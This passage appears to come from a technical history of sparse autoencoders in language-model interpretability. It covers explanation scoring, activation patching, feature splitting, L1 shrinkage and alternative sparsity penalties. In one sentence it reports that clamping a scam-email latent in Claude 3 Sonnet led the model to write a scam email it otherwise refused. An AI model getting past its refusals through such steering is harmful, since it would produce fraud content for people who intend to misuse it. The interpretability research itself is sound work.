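When OpenAI announced the scoring method, it reported that the vast majority of its explanations scored poorly, and warned that even a high-scoring explanation describes only a correlation and might fail on unfamiliar text. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the 0.6% of neurons that GPT-4 had explained best. These neurons activated 64% of the time when their explanations implied they would, and the explanations covered only half of the actual activations. Interventions on these neurons gave no evidence that they played the causal role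 the explanations suggested.

Part of a score can also come from merely distinguishing the high-activation passages from the random ones, as Cunningham's summer results had suggested. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, measured this on 400 neurons from OpenAI's release, whose files list the five high-activation passages first. GPT-4's simulations scored 0.160 on average, while a rule that used only the order of the passages scored 0.227. Chen concludes that one can learn little about an explanation from the level of its score, but found no proof that published rankings are wrong.

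Individual scores are unstable too. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) drew new test passages for the same latents in Pythia-160M and found that the simulation scores from one draw did not predict those from the next. The random draw accounted for 59% of the variance in scores, and the type of SAE for less than 7%. Averages over many latents were much steadier. So the scores of the five latents above mean little individually, but Cunningham's comparison uses the score in the way most likely to be reliable, by comparing averages and putting every method through the same pipeline. The large gap in the early layers is good evidence, though the small differences in the last two layers are weak evidence in either direction.

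### Changing a name by patching latents

A latent can be easy to describe even if the language model doesn't use it. To test whether the model used the latents, Cunningham's team chose indirect object identification, a task that researchers had already studied closely in transformers. The model has to continue a text such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", where the right answer is "Bob".

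They ran Pythia-410M on this base sentence and on a target sentence with another name, such as Vanessa, in place of Bob. At one layer, they changed a chosen set $F$ of latents from their base values $f_i$ to their target values $\bar{f}_i$:

$$x' = x + \sum_{i \in F} (\bar{f}_i - f_i)\, d_i$$

The rest of the model then continued from $x'$. The team used KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical, to measure how far the model's predictions still were from those on the target sentence. A search algorithm called ACDC chose the order in which to add latents to $F$, and likewise for the components found by PCA.

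At layer 11 of the model's 24, reaching a given divergence took fewer latents than PCA components and a smaller total change to the activation vector. An SAE trained without the L1 penalty did not have this advantage, so the benefit came from sparsity.

However, the SAE outperformed PCA only on small edits and did worse on complete ones. If $F$ contains every latent, the formula becomes $x' = \hat{x}_{\text{target}} + (x - \hat{x})$, so the result keeps whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct in the base sentence and lacks whatever it failed to reconstruct in the target sentence. A full set of PCA components has no reconstruction error, so patching all of them produces the target vector. The team acknowledged the SAE's limitation in a post about the paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Directions in Language Models*. Sparser dictionaries left a larger divergence.

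This is evidence that the latents affect behaviour, but not that the model normally relies on them. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, describe a case from other work in which a patch changed a model's answer by activating a dormant pathway. PCA was also a fairly weak baseline, since it uses no information about the task. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, later proposed comparing SAEs with dictionaries that researchers build from the concepts the task is known to require.

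### The apostrophe latent and the damage to predictions

The September paper's most detailed case study is of latent 556 in a Pythia-70M dictionary. Nearly all of its strong activations were on apostrophes, and its weaker ones were mostly on other punctuation. When the team removed the latent's contribution from the residual stream, the score of "s" as the next token fell more than the score of any other token. These results are consistent with the latent detecting the apostrophe in "Dave's" or "let's" and helping the model predict the "s" that follows.

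Other apostrophes had their own latents, one for contexts like "I'll" and another for contexts like "don't". The team found latent 556 by looking for the latent most active on the apostrophe in a test sentence, so it is not a typical example. For comparison, they looked for the single dimension of the residual stream that best represented apostrophes. Its highest values were often on apostrophes, but its middle and lower values were on many unrelated tokens.

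They also traced the causes of one latent in the last layer, which raised the probability of a closing parenthesis. They took 20 contexts in which its activation was at least half its maximum, removed each latent of the previous layer in turn, and noted which removals weakened it most. Repeating this layer by layer gave a small tree of earlier latents that represented reasons to expect a closing parenthesis, such as dates and acronyms. They also tried to find such connections from the model's weights alone, but got no meaningful results.

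Despite these latents, the SAE's reconstruction was poor. When the team spliced its output into layer 2 of Pythia-70M, perplexity on the Pile, a large public collection of text, rose from 25 to 40. Perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy loss, so the loss rose by $\ln(40/25) \approx 0.47$ nats. On average, the model went from being as uncertain as if it were choosing among 25 equally likely tokens to as uncertain as if it were choosing among 40. This is a large increase from a change at a single layer, especially for a method meant to show what that layer does.

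In a section of its post headed "Did We Find All the Features?", the team answered "No." They thought that people with more skill in machine learning might be able to remove the remaining error, or that the model might represent some features in a way that no sum of directions can capture. As remedies, the paper suggested other SAE architectures and training on the change in the model's output instead of on reconstruction error. Both became active lines of research within months.

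### Eight billion vectors from a one-layer model

Bricken's group studied a transformer with one attention layer and one MLP layer, which they called "the simplest language model we profoundly don't understand". It had a residual stream of 128 dimensions and 512 MLP neurons, and they trained it on 100 billion tokens from the Pile. They chose such a small model for three reasons. It probably had fewer features to find than a larger model. Training it for a very long time took little compute and might lead to cleaner representations. And because only the final step that scores the next token comes after the MLP layer, they could read off a latent's effect on the output almost directly.

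They trained SAEs on the activations of the 512 neurons, with dictionaries ranging from 512 to 131,072 latents, and studied one with 4,096 latents in the most detail. Each training run used about 8 billion activation vectors without repeating any, at least 160 times as many as in the September paper. More data made the latents look sharper and easier to interpret.

Their encoder subtracts a learned constant before doing anything else, and the decoder adds the same constant back:

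$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

This tied bias, which they call the pre-encoder bias, moves the origin to the middle of the data. Neuron activations after a ReLU are never negative, so the vectors all lie to one side of zero. Without the bias, the SAE would have to use some of its latents on every token to rebuild the average vector. On toy problems whose data had such an offset, SAEs without the two tied biases failed. The group initialized the bias at the data's geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors.

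### Resampling dead latents

A latent that never activates also stops learning. A small change to its weights leaves its value at zero, so the loss doesn't change and training doesn't adjust the weights. Cunningham's team had accepted these dead latents. Bricken's group restarted them four times during training, after 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000 of the million steps.

A latent counted as dead if it had not activated in the previous 12,500 steps, or about 100 million activation vectors. The group then ran the SAE on 819,200 vectors and picked one at random for each dead latent, with a probability proportional to the square of the SAE's loss on that vector. The chosen vector, scaled to length one, became the latent's new direction in the decoder. It also became the latent's template in the encoder, scaled to a fifth of the average length of the live latents' templates, and the encoder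 bias was set to zero. The restarted latent therefore represented an input the SAE had been reconstructing badly, but it activated only weakly at first and so did not disturb the other latents much. The group also cleared the optimiser's memory of past updates for the weights it had reset.

This worked better than either doing nothing or giving dead latents new random weights, although the loss still jumped at each restart. In the main dictionary, 168 of the 4,096 latents ended up dead. Another 292 formed what the group called the ultralow density cluster. These latents activated on fewer than one token in a million and mostly made no sense. The group left out both kinds when judging interpretability.

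In *Open Source Replication and Commentary*, Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher outside Anthropic, reproduced the main results on another one-layer model, using a simpler method of resampling latents. About 60% of the latents were active on fewer than one token in 10,000, a looser threshold for rare activity than the original paper's. Nearly all of these latents had the same encoder direction. That direction appeared again in a second SAE trained with a different random seed, and Nanda could not work out what it meant. Resampling was also not enough for large dictionaries. In a February 2024 note on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability site, Templeton, Batson and Henighan wrote that most latents in the very wide SAEs had ended up in the ultralow density cluster. The 131,072-latent dictionary was therefore much smaller in practice than its size suggests.

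### Blinded ratings and the Arabic script latent

The Anthropic group trusted human judgement more than any automatic measure. Adam Jermyn, a member of the group, rated latents and neurons without knowing which were which. For each one, the group divided the range from zero to the maximum activation into 11 equal intervals and sampled text from every interval, because a neuron can seem to have one meaning if a researcher looks only at its strongest activations.

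Jermyn scored on a 14-point scale, with up to 3 points for confidence in an interpretation, 5 for how well the activations fitted it, 3 for how well the effects on the next token fitted it, and 3 for how specific it was. Over 412 intervals from 162 latents and neurons, the median was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where 0 means that Jermyn could not come up with any interpretation. Stronger activations fitted the interpretations better than weaker ones, so the directions of some latents may have been off by a small angle.

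The weakness of this test is that its only rater was an author of the paper. Blinding helps, but someone familiar with SAEs may be able to guess from the examples whether they come from a latent or a neuron. Even so, bias alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 12 points on a 14-point scale, and automated scoring with Anthropic's Claude 2 also favoured the latents. In one version, Claude used an explanation to judge whether the latent or neuron would make a particular token more likely to come next. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

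The group's best-known example is a latent for Arabic script. Tokens in that script were 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active. Arabic script's share was 25% at the weakest activations and 98% where the latent's value was above 5. The latent was inactive on some Arabic, such as several instances of the prefix "al-", where a different Arabic latent was active instead.

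When the group removed the latent's contribution, the model became worse at predicting Arabic text. When they fixed the latent at its maximum value and gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10, it continued in Arabic script instead of counting. The group had trained the SAE only on the activation vectors, not on what the model did with them, so these effects are independent evidence that the model uses the direction.

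No single neuron was equivalent to this latent. The closest one responded to a mixture of non-English languages, and the latent's direction gave substantial weight to 27 neurons. An SAE trained on a second transformer, identical except for its random seed, had a latent whose activations correlated at 0.91 with those of the original latent. The group admitted that they had picked this latent and three others for detailed study because they were easy to test. Across the whole dictionary, latents had a median correlation of 0.72 with their best match in the second model, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

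### The control with shuffled weights

Latents could be interpretable merely because text is full of patterns, regardless of what the model has learned. To test this, Bricken's group shuffled the entries within each of the transformer's weight matrices and trained another SAE on the resulting activations. Shuffling preserves the distribution of the weights but destroys everything the model learned through their arrangement.

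The shuffled model still produced many clear latents, but most of these responded to a single token, such as "span" or "file". The others activated on seemingly arbitrary pieces of broad contexts such as code or LaTeX, and Bricken's group could make little sense of them. Human raters favoured the trained model. The group concluded that training had given the activations a richer structure than the text alone could give them.

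The automated scores for activations, however, favored the shuffled model. The paper's appendix reports that its latents had a higher median score than the trained model's. Single-token latents are trivial to explain and predict, and the shuffled model had more of them. Among the remaining latents, the trained model's scored higher, and the shuffled model's scored about as badly as ordinary neurons. The appendix thus gave early evidence that automated scores reward simple latents, and *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* later confirmed this on larger models. The test of effects on the next token did distinguish the two models, because the shuffled model's latents scored 50%, the same as guessing.

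### Feature splitting

Larger dictionaries often had several more specific latents where a smaller dictionary had just one, which Bricken's group called feature splitting. Their clearest example is base64, a way of writing computer data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. The dictionary with 512 latents had one for base64, the dictionary with 4,096 had three, and the dictionary with 16,384 had many more.

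Of the three latents, one was active mainly on letters and another mainly on digits. This distinction is useful to the model because two digits in a row usually form a single token, so a token with one digit is unlikely to have another digit after it. The third latent puzzled the group until they decoded the strings it responded to. These contained readable text, while the strings for the other two mostly did not, a distinction the group had not thought to look for.

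The group conjectured that the model has a large set of true features, many of them in tight clusters with similar directions, and that each latent in a small dictionary stands for a whole cluster. If so, the dictionary size doesn't have to be exactly right, since a smaller dictionary is still a useful summary. The conjecture also fits the September paper, which found no knee.

But splitting may come partly from the SAE itself. One of the larger dictionaries had more than a hundred latents for the word "the", each for a different context, such as "the" in physics. Suppose the model represents "the" and physics as two separate, perpendicular features. When both are active with strength 1, an SAE with one latent for each has a total activation of 2, which the L1 penalty applies to. An SAE with a single latent for the combination can reconstruct the same vector with an activation of only $\sqrt{2}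 \approx 1.41$. Given enough latents, training therefore favours the combination even if the model has no such feature.

Bricken's group raised this possibility but thought many of the combined features were real. If the model represented "the" and physics separately, its prediction could only add the usual effects of each. A dedicated feature would let it predict the nouns that follow "the" in physics more precisely. The experiments could not show how many of the latents were real in this sense, and whether a larger dictionary is better depends largely on the answer.

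### How much of the layer the latents explained

When the reconstruction from the 4,096-latent dictionary replaced the MLP activations, the model kept 79% of the loss reduction that the MLP layer provides, a measure called loss recovered. A dictionary with 131,072 latents and the same L1 coefficient recovered 94.5%. Lowering the coefficient could also raise the loss recovered, but would make the latent activations less sparse.

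Bricken's group thought these percentages were overestimates, because deleting the whole layer is such a poor baseline. They could reach similar figures by training a new transformer with a much smaller MLP layer. They also expected the last few percent to be the hardest to explain, since these might depend on very many rare features.

They also found no single metric for judging whether an SAE was good. They had hoped that the best one would minimise the total information needed to describe the dictionary and the data, but some SAEs with hundreds of active latents did better on this measure than sparser ones. They relied instead on reading examples, checking how often latents activated, measuring reconstruction error and using toy models.

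### The two designs side by side

| | September paper | October paper |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Pythia-70M and 410M, with 6 and 24 layers | one-layer model made for the study |
| Main site | residual stream | MLP neurons |
| Activation vectors per run | 5 to 50 million | 8 billion |
| Latents per dimension | 0.5 to 8 | 1 to 256 |
| Encoder and decoder | one shared matrix | separate matrices |
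| Constant in the decoder | no | yes, also subtracted from the input |
| Dead latents | left dead | resampled |

Robert Huben, who co-wrote the September paper, went through most of these differences in *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours* and regarded the two projects as a form of replication. That is fair for the basic claim, since two teams found interpretable latents with different code, in different kinds of model and at different sites. It's much harder to say which design choices mattered, because the projects differed in nearly everything and Bricken's group did not rigorously test their own modifications one at a time.

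The case against tied weights is the clearest. Suppose two latents have directions $d_1 = (1, 0)$ and $d_2 = (0.8, 0.6)$, which have a cosine similarity of 0.8. If only the second feature is present, with strength 1, a tied encoder gives the first latent a reading of 0.8, close to the 1 it would give if only the first feature were present at that strength. A separate encoder can use the template $(1, -1.33)$ for the first latent, which gives a reading of 1 for the first feature and about 0 for the second. The best template for detecting a feature therefore differs from the feature's direction when other directions overlap with it, as many do under superposition. In Bricken's SAEs, latents with similar directions had learned encoder templates that leaned away from each other in this way. Nanda found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between a latent's template and its direction.

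### What "first" can mean

Which paper was first depends on the criterion, but neither was the first to apply sparse coding to language representations. Earlier work had applied it to word embeddings and BERT, and Lamsiyah and colleagues point to sparse sentence embeddings from 2018. Conjecture's December 2022 report contained the first demonstration that an SAE could recover known features from superposition, as well as the first trial of an SAE on a language model, which was unsuccessful.

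The first convincing results on a language model came from the summer 2023 posts by Riggs and Cunningham and the September paper that grew out of them. That paper included comparisons with several other methods, a causal test and downloadable models. The October paper, by Bricken's group, was the first broad analysis. The group published the latents of 90 dictionaries for anyone to browse and described phenomena, such as feature splitting, that became standard topics in later research.

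The two lines of work were partly connected. Trenton Bricken had commented on the Conjecture report before its release and, according to *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, had replicated its toy experiments by the summer of 2023. Huben wrote that both teams had followed the report's lead, but admitted not knowing how directly it had inspired Anthropic. Bricken's group pointed out that Anthropic's paper on toy models had already suggested dictionary learning as a way to undo superposition. But the group credited Sharkey and his co-authors with focusing on SAEs when Anthropic's team was still exploring them as one approach among several.

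Later summaries often miss these distinctions. In *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) begin their history of SAEs for language models in late 2023 and attribute both papers to Anthropic, although none of the September paper's authors worked there. The September paper may also appear in reference lists under either Cunningham or Huben, because Huben is the first author of the version published at the ICLR conference in 2024.

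## The L1 penalty, shrinkage and other sparsity penalties

Both autumn 2023 papers used an L1 penalty to train their SAEs, although the goal was to lower L0. L1 is much easier to train on, but besides making the latents sparse, it makes their values too small. Much of the work in early 2024 went into measuring this side effect and looking for penalties without it.

### Why L1 stands in for L0

For a single token, L0 is the number of active latents. Training uses the gradient, which measures how much the loss would change if each parameter changed very slightly. If a latent's value drops from 0.80 to 0.79, the number of active latents stays the same, so the gradient of L0 is zero. The number drops by one only when the value reaches zero, so the gradient doesn't indicate which latents to weaken. Trying every possible set of latents is also impractical, because that is the NP-hard problem from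 compressed sensing.

The L1 penalty, $c\sum_i f_i$, has a useful gradient. It equals $c$ for every active latent, however large or small, so a drop from 0.80 to 0.79 lowers the penalty by $0.01c$. Because this push stays constant as a value approaches zero, L1 produces exact zeros, whereas a penalty on the squares of the values would push less and less and leave many tiny values behind. L1 is also convex, so for a fixed dictionary the search for the best latent values can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't the best one. Later, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained on L0 itself by estimating its average gradient over many tokens.

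### How the penalty shrinks latent values

Suppose there is one latent with a direction of length one, and its feature is present with true strength $g$. The SAE has to choose a latent value $a$ that minimises

$$(a - g)^2 + c\,a$$

Setting the derivative $2(a - g) + c$ to zero gives

$$a = g - \frac{c}{2}$$

If the true strength is 2 and $c = 1$, the best value is 1.5. It gives a reconstruction error of 0.25 and a penalty of 1.5, for a total of 1.75, while the correct value of 2 gives no error but a penalty of 2. A reader of the Conjecture report came up with this example after Sharkey remarked that the penalty makes values too small. The reader had previously thought L1 was exactly the right penalty for sparse reconstruction.

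The L1 penalty lowers every feature's strength by the same amount, so weak features lose the largest share of theirs. With $c = 1$, a strength of 10 becomes 9.5, which is 5% too low, and a strength of 1 becomes 0.5, which is 50% too low. Any strength below 0.5 becomes zero, and the feature vanishes from the reconstruction.

The same subtraction also removes false positives. Removing both false positives in the five-latent example means subtracting 0.9 from every value, which requires a coefficient of 1.8. With L1, one number sets both the threshold for being active and the error on every value above it, so making the code sparser also increases shrinkage.

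Statisticians know the same effect from the Lasso, a form of linear regression with an L1 penalty on its coefficients. The name stands for "least absolute shrinkage and selection operator", because the method selects a few variables and shrinks their coefficients. One standard remedy is to use the Lasso only to select the variables, then refit the regression on them without a penalty.

### Measuring shrinkage in Pythia-70M

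In early 2024, Benjamin Wright and Lee Sharkey tried this remedy on SAEs. They trained an SAE with 2,048 latents on the residual stream after each of Pythia-70M's six layers, making six passes through 100 million tokens of web text. The SAEs had an L0 between 13 and 81. Wright and Sharkey divided the squared error by the 512 dimensions of the stream, so in their version of the formula each latent loses $512c/2$, or about 0.5 with their coefficient of 0.002.

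To test whether the values were too small, they compared the length of each reconstruction with the length of the original vector. On average, the reconstructions were only 84% to 89% as long as the originals in the first five layers, but 99.5% as long in the last layer.

Short reconstructions are not proof of shrinkage, because a reconstruction that simply leaves something out is short too. If a vector has two perpendicular parts of length 3 and 4, its own length is 5. An SAE that reproduces the longer part perfectly and misses the other gives a reconstruction of length 4, or 80%, without shrinking anything. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, used a better measure, which they took from the work on gated SAEs:

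$$\gamma = \arg\min_{\gamma'}\; \mathbb{E}\,\|\hat{x}/\gamma' - x\|^2$$

This finds the single factor by which the reconstructions are too small. In the example, $\gamma$ is 1 because no rescaling would help. It would be 0.8 if the SAE had reproduced both parts at 80% of their length. On models trained to play board games, $\gamma$ was around 0.98 for chess and 0.80 for Othello, so shrinkage depends a lot on the data and the model.

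### Fine-tuning without the penalty

To correct shrinkage, Wright and Sharkey took a trained SAE, gave each latent a scale factor between the encoder and the decoder, and trained some of the parameters further without a sparsity penalty. They tried training six different sets of parameters. Three sets included some or all of the encoder, and training them without the penalty made far more latents active, so they set those aside. The other three left the encoder frozen, so the same latents were active on each token as before. Most variants converged within 20 to 30 million tokens.

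| Parameters trained | Reduction in squared error | Reduction in perplexity gap |
|---|---|---|
| All, with the penalty still on (control) | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Scale factors | 6.0% | 15.6% |
| Scale factors and decoder constant | 6.1% | 16.2% |
| Scale factors, decoder constant and decoder directions | 8.8% | 24.1% |

The perplexity gap is how much the language model's perplexity rises when the reconstruction is spliced in. The full decoder variant, for example, lowered the spliced perplexity after the first layer from 94 to 79. It also brought the reconstructions to 92–98% of the original length in the first five layers. The decoder directions hardly changed, with an average cosine similarity of 0.98 to the old ones. Scaling alone is the safest variant for interpretation, because it changes neither the directions nor the tokens on which a latent is active.

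These gains are real and took little work, but about 91% of the squared error remained. One reason is that the penalty subtracts a constant in the formula, and no single scale factor for a latent can undo that. A value of 0.5 would need doubling to get back to 1, while 9.5 would need an increase of only about 5% to get back to 10. A reader asked why Wright and Sharkey hadn't just added the missing constant back. Fine-tuning also can't restore features that the penalty had pushed to zero.

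Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested a more complete correction on SAEs trained on a toy model that represents 32 features in 8 dimensions. The correction kept the set of active latents fixed and refitted their values. For the L1 SAE, the values rose by 22.5% and the refit closed 91% of the reconstruction gap. For a TopK SAE, which keeps a fixed number of the largest pre-activations and has no penalty, the values changed by only 0.05%. In the toy model, an SAE can get little else wrong besides the values. In Pythia-70M, the SAE may also have the wrong directions or pick the wrong latents, and better values would not fix either problem. Rajamanoharan and colleagues' later work on gated SAEs also found that fixing shrinkage gives only part of the possible improvement.

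### An unexpected link with frequency

The formula implies that a feature's frequency should not affect how much its latent shrinks. If the feature is present on a fraction $p$ of tokens, the error and the penalty are both multiplied by $p$, which cancels out. The formula also implies that weak latents should need larger scale factors than strong ones, because they lose the same constant from a smaller value.

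Wright and Sharkey tested both predictions on layer 5. The prediction about strength held, with a correlation of −0.71 between the logarithm of a latent's average activation and its learned scale factor. The absolute increase in average activation had a correlation of only −0.08 with strength, as a constant loss of activation would imply.

More frequent latents did need larger scale factors, though, with a correlation of 0.79, or 0.65 after controlling for strength. The two researchers had expected that rare latents might be too small for another reason, called regression dilution. Interference causes a larger share of a rare latent's activations, and noise in an input lowers the coefficient that a regression learns for it. But this problem arises in the encoder, which they had frozen, so it could not explain the result.

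They concluded that the penalty mainly suppresses latents that are frequent but weak. They did not find out why frequency matters. The formula treats each latent in isolation, but frequent latents are more often active alongside others with overlapping directions. Interactions between latents are therefore one possible cause, which the original experiments did not test.

### Closing the loophole in the L1 penalty

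L1 has another flaw, unrelated to shrinkage. It ignores the length of a latent's decoder direction, so the SAEs of 2023 had to keep that length fixed. Otherwise, an SAE could halve a latent's value and double the length of its direction, which would halve that latent's penalty without changing the reconstruction or L0.

In the April issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Tom Conerly and colleagues described a different solution, which lets the lengths vary but includes them in the penalty:

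$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i\,\|d_i\|$$

Halving $f_i$ and doubling $\|d_i\|$ now leaves the penalty unchanged. After training, the team rescaled each latent so that $d_i$ had length one, without changing any reconstruction.

They believed this was their most important change since the October paper, although they had not tested every change separately. They also rescaled the activation vectors to an average length of the square root of their number of dimensions, so that a given $\lambda$ would mean the same thing for models of different sizes. They raised $\lambda$ gradually from zero over the first 5% of training steps. The old recipe had often produced many dead or nearly identical latents in large dictionaries. With the new one, fewer than 1% of latents were dead at the end of training, even without resampling, and dictionaries could grow to several million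 latents.

The team published results for SAEs with 131,072 latents on small transformers. For the MLP layer of a one-layer model, a $\lambda$ of 2 gave an L0 of 100 and recovered 98.3% of the loss. Raising $\lambda$ to 10 lowered the L0 to 20 and the loss recovered to 91.4%. The residual stream of a four-layer model was harder to reconstruct, with 90.4% of the loss recovered at an L0 of 33.

The new penalty shrinks values just as much as the old one. The derivation is the same, with $f_i\|d_i\|$ in place of $a$. Anthropic's team listed shrinkage among their unsolved problems. They also noticed that L1 and L0 are only loosely connected. In some cases, training for twice as long with half the latents changed the squared error and the L1 term by less than 1% but lowered L0 by 30%.

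### Claude 3 Sonnet

A month later, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied this recipe to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. It was the first big test of SAEs on a model in public use. The team trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model, all with $\lambda = 5$.

| Latents | Dead latents | Latents still alive, approximately |
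|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million |

A latent counted as dead if it was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. All three SAEs had an L0 below 300 and explained at least 65% of the variance. Dead latents reappeared at this scale, despite the results from small models.

Many of the latents were nonetheless impressive. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and pictures, even though the SAEs had been trained only on text. Others responded to discussions of brain science, deception or errors in code, often in several languages. When the team fixed a latent for scam emails at ten times its maximum value, Claude wrote a scam email that it otherwise refused to write. The team picked its main examples partly because they were easy to interpret, so these examples don't show how common such latents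 are. But an SAE can evidently contain latents that a person can name and use even if its reconstructions are inaccurate.

Templeton and her co-authors thought that shrinkage "significantly harms" SAEs regardless of how many latents they have or how much compute goes into training them. Their method of choosing settings could not have corrected it. They had no agreed measure of quality, so they used the training loss to decide how many latents to train and for how long. That loss includes the L1 term, so an SAE with correctly sized values scores worse than one with shrunken values. They acknowledged that they did not know how to weigh reconstruction against sparsity, or whether a different objective would be a better guide.

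### Penalties that press less on large values

The obvious way to reduce shrinkage during training is to use a penalty that pushes strongly on values near zero and hardly at all on large ones. Three groups tried such penalties in 2024. The table compares the penalties for a single latent with a coefficient of 1. The last column gives the value that minimises squared error plus penalty when the true strength is 2.

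| Penalty | Gradient at 0.01 | Gradient at 1 | Gradient at 5 | Best value when the truth is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f$ (L1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.50 |
| $\sqrt{f}$ | 5 | 0.5 | 0.22 | 1.81 |
| $\tanh(f)$ | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.0002 | 1.96 |
| $f^{0.2}$ | 8.0 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 1.94 |

All three alternatives shrink a strong latent much less than L1 does. Researchers tune each penalty's coefficient separately, so the columns are useful for comparing the penalties' shapes but not their overall strengths.

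### The square root

In *Improving SAE's by Sqrt()-ing L1 & Removing Lowest Activating Features*, Riggs and Brinkmann (2024) noted that a latent's weak activations tend to make less sense than its strong ones. They first set every latent value below 0.1 to zero in an existing SAE for Pythia-70M. This halved L0 and raised the spliced model's loss by only about 0.08. If the weak activations had modelled only noise, removing them should have increased the squared error without affecting the model's predictions. Both the squared error and the predictions got worse, so the weak activations carried some useful information.

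Lucia Quirke then trained SAEs with the penalty

$$\lambda \sum_i \sqrt{f_i}$$

whose gradient is $\lambda / (2\sqrt{f_i})$. It grows without limit as a value approaches zero and fades slowly as the value rises. At most levels of sparsity, these SAEs had a lower loss than L1 SAEs with the same L0, though they did worse below an L0 of about 15. The biggest improvement was in the length of the reconstructions, which is what one would expect from less shrinkage, but their direction improved too. The median value of an active latent rose from 0.28 to 0.43.

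A fourth-root penalty, which is steeper than the square root near zero and flatter at larger values, gave worse results. Riggs and Brinkmann suspected that the right shape depends on the typical size of the activations, since the points where the curves cross are arbitrary.

The drawback was that more latents were active on fewer than one token in 100,000, and Anthropic's researchers had found such latents to be mostly meaningless. The steep gradient near zero may be the cause, because it pushes a slightly active latent very strongly towards inactivity. The count is rough, however, because the statistics came from only 100,000 tokens, so the threshold amounts to a single activation. The two researchers did not systematically compare how interpretable the latents were.

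### Tanh and the dense latents

Anthropic's team had tried a penalty that stops pushing altogether. In the February issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Adam Jermyn and colleagues described SAEs with the penalty

$$\frac{A}{B}\sum_i \tanh(B f_i)$$

The tanh function rises in a straight line near zero and then levels off at 1. The gradient is therefore $A$ for a barely active latent and almost zero for a strongly active one. An L1 penalty with coefficient $A$ has the same gradient for a barely active latent. $B$ sets how soon the curve flattens.

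The tanh SAEs recovered more of the loss at every L0, often by a wide margin, but their latents were much harder to interpret. The team traced the problem to latents that were active far too often, some on more than 10% of tokens. L0 doesn't reveal this because it is only the sum of how often each latent is active. A hundred latents each active on 20% of tokens add 20 to L0, as much as 20,000 latents each active on 0.1% of tokens, though the rarer latents are much more likely to represent specific concepts.

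Jermyn's group varied both parameters widely and made small changes to the SAE, but the dense latents remained. One idea was that L1 works partly because it penalises strong activations, which keeps latents from being both strong and common. But if only the total push towards zero mattered, a strong enough tanh penalty should also have eliminated the dense latents, and it did not. The group dropped the method without understanding the cause. This was an early sign that a better balance of sparsity and fidelity can come with worse latents. Rajamanoharan and colleagues later found dense latents in TopK and JumpReLU SAEs too, neither of which penalises large values.

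Tanh itself made a comeback. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) for January describe a recipe that combines it with the decoder lengths from April 2024 and with JumpReLU, an activation function with a learned threshold for each latent:

$$\lambda \sum_i \tanh\big(4 f_i\,\|d_i\|\big)$$

The team raised $\lambda$ over all of training instead of just the first 5%, and added a small penalty on inactive latents to keep them from dying. They presented these settings as a starting point for other groups. The update doesn't compare interpretability, so it doesn't show whether the dense latents were still a problem.

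### Annealing from L1 towards L0

Karvonen, Wright and their co-authors used a penalty whose shape changes during training:

$$\lambda_s \sum_i f_i^{\,p_s}$$

Here $s$ is the training step. When $p$ is 1, this is the L1 penalty. As $p$ approaches 0, every positive value raised to the power $p$ approaches 1, so the sum approaches L0. The gradient is $\lambda p f^{p-1}$. For $p$ below 1, the gradient is large for activations near zero and small for strong ones, and lowering $p$ increases this contrast.

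In early experiments, the team found that training with a low $p$ from the start got stuck in poor solutions, which is a risk with any non-convex penalty. Latents that start out weak are pushed to zero before they can find a useful direction, while the penalty barely changes those that start out strong. The team therefore kept $p$ at 1 for the first 10,000 steps and then lowered it steadily to 0.2, a method they call p-annealing.

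Lowering $p$ also changes the size of the penalty. A value of 0.01 contributes 0.01 when $p$ is 1 but 0.40 when $p$ is 0.2. With a fixed coefficient, the penalty was far too weak early on, and the results were worse than with a constant $p$. So at each step the team used latent values from recent batches to adjust the coefficient:

$$\lambda_{s+1} = \lambda_s\,\frac{\sum f^{\,p_s}}{\sum f^{\,p_{s+1}}}$$

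This keeps the total penalty about the same when $p$ changes.

They tested the method on two small transformers trained to predict moves in chess and Othello. The properties that a model ought to represent, such as a knight on f3, are easier to list for board games than for ordinary text. For each property, they found the latent that best detected it and computed its F1 score, then averaged these scores into a measure called coverage.

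SAEs trained with p-annealing consistently beat ordinary L1 SAEs on coverage and on the usual measures of sparsity and fidelity, and they had much less shrinkage. Their coverage was similar to that of gated SAEs, which use 50% more computation to process each vector, though gated SAEs sometimes recovered more of the loss. Here, unlike with tanh, penalizing large values less gave better latents by a measure that did not depend on reconstruction.

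This result is limited mainly because the team chose the properties itself and success on board positions may not carry over to language. Even the best SAE had a coverage of only 0.48 for the positions of chess pieces, compared with 0.98 for linear probes, simple classifiers that researchers train separately for each property.

### One advantage of penalising large values

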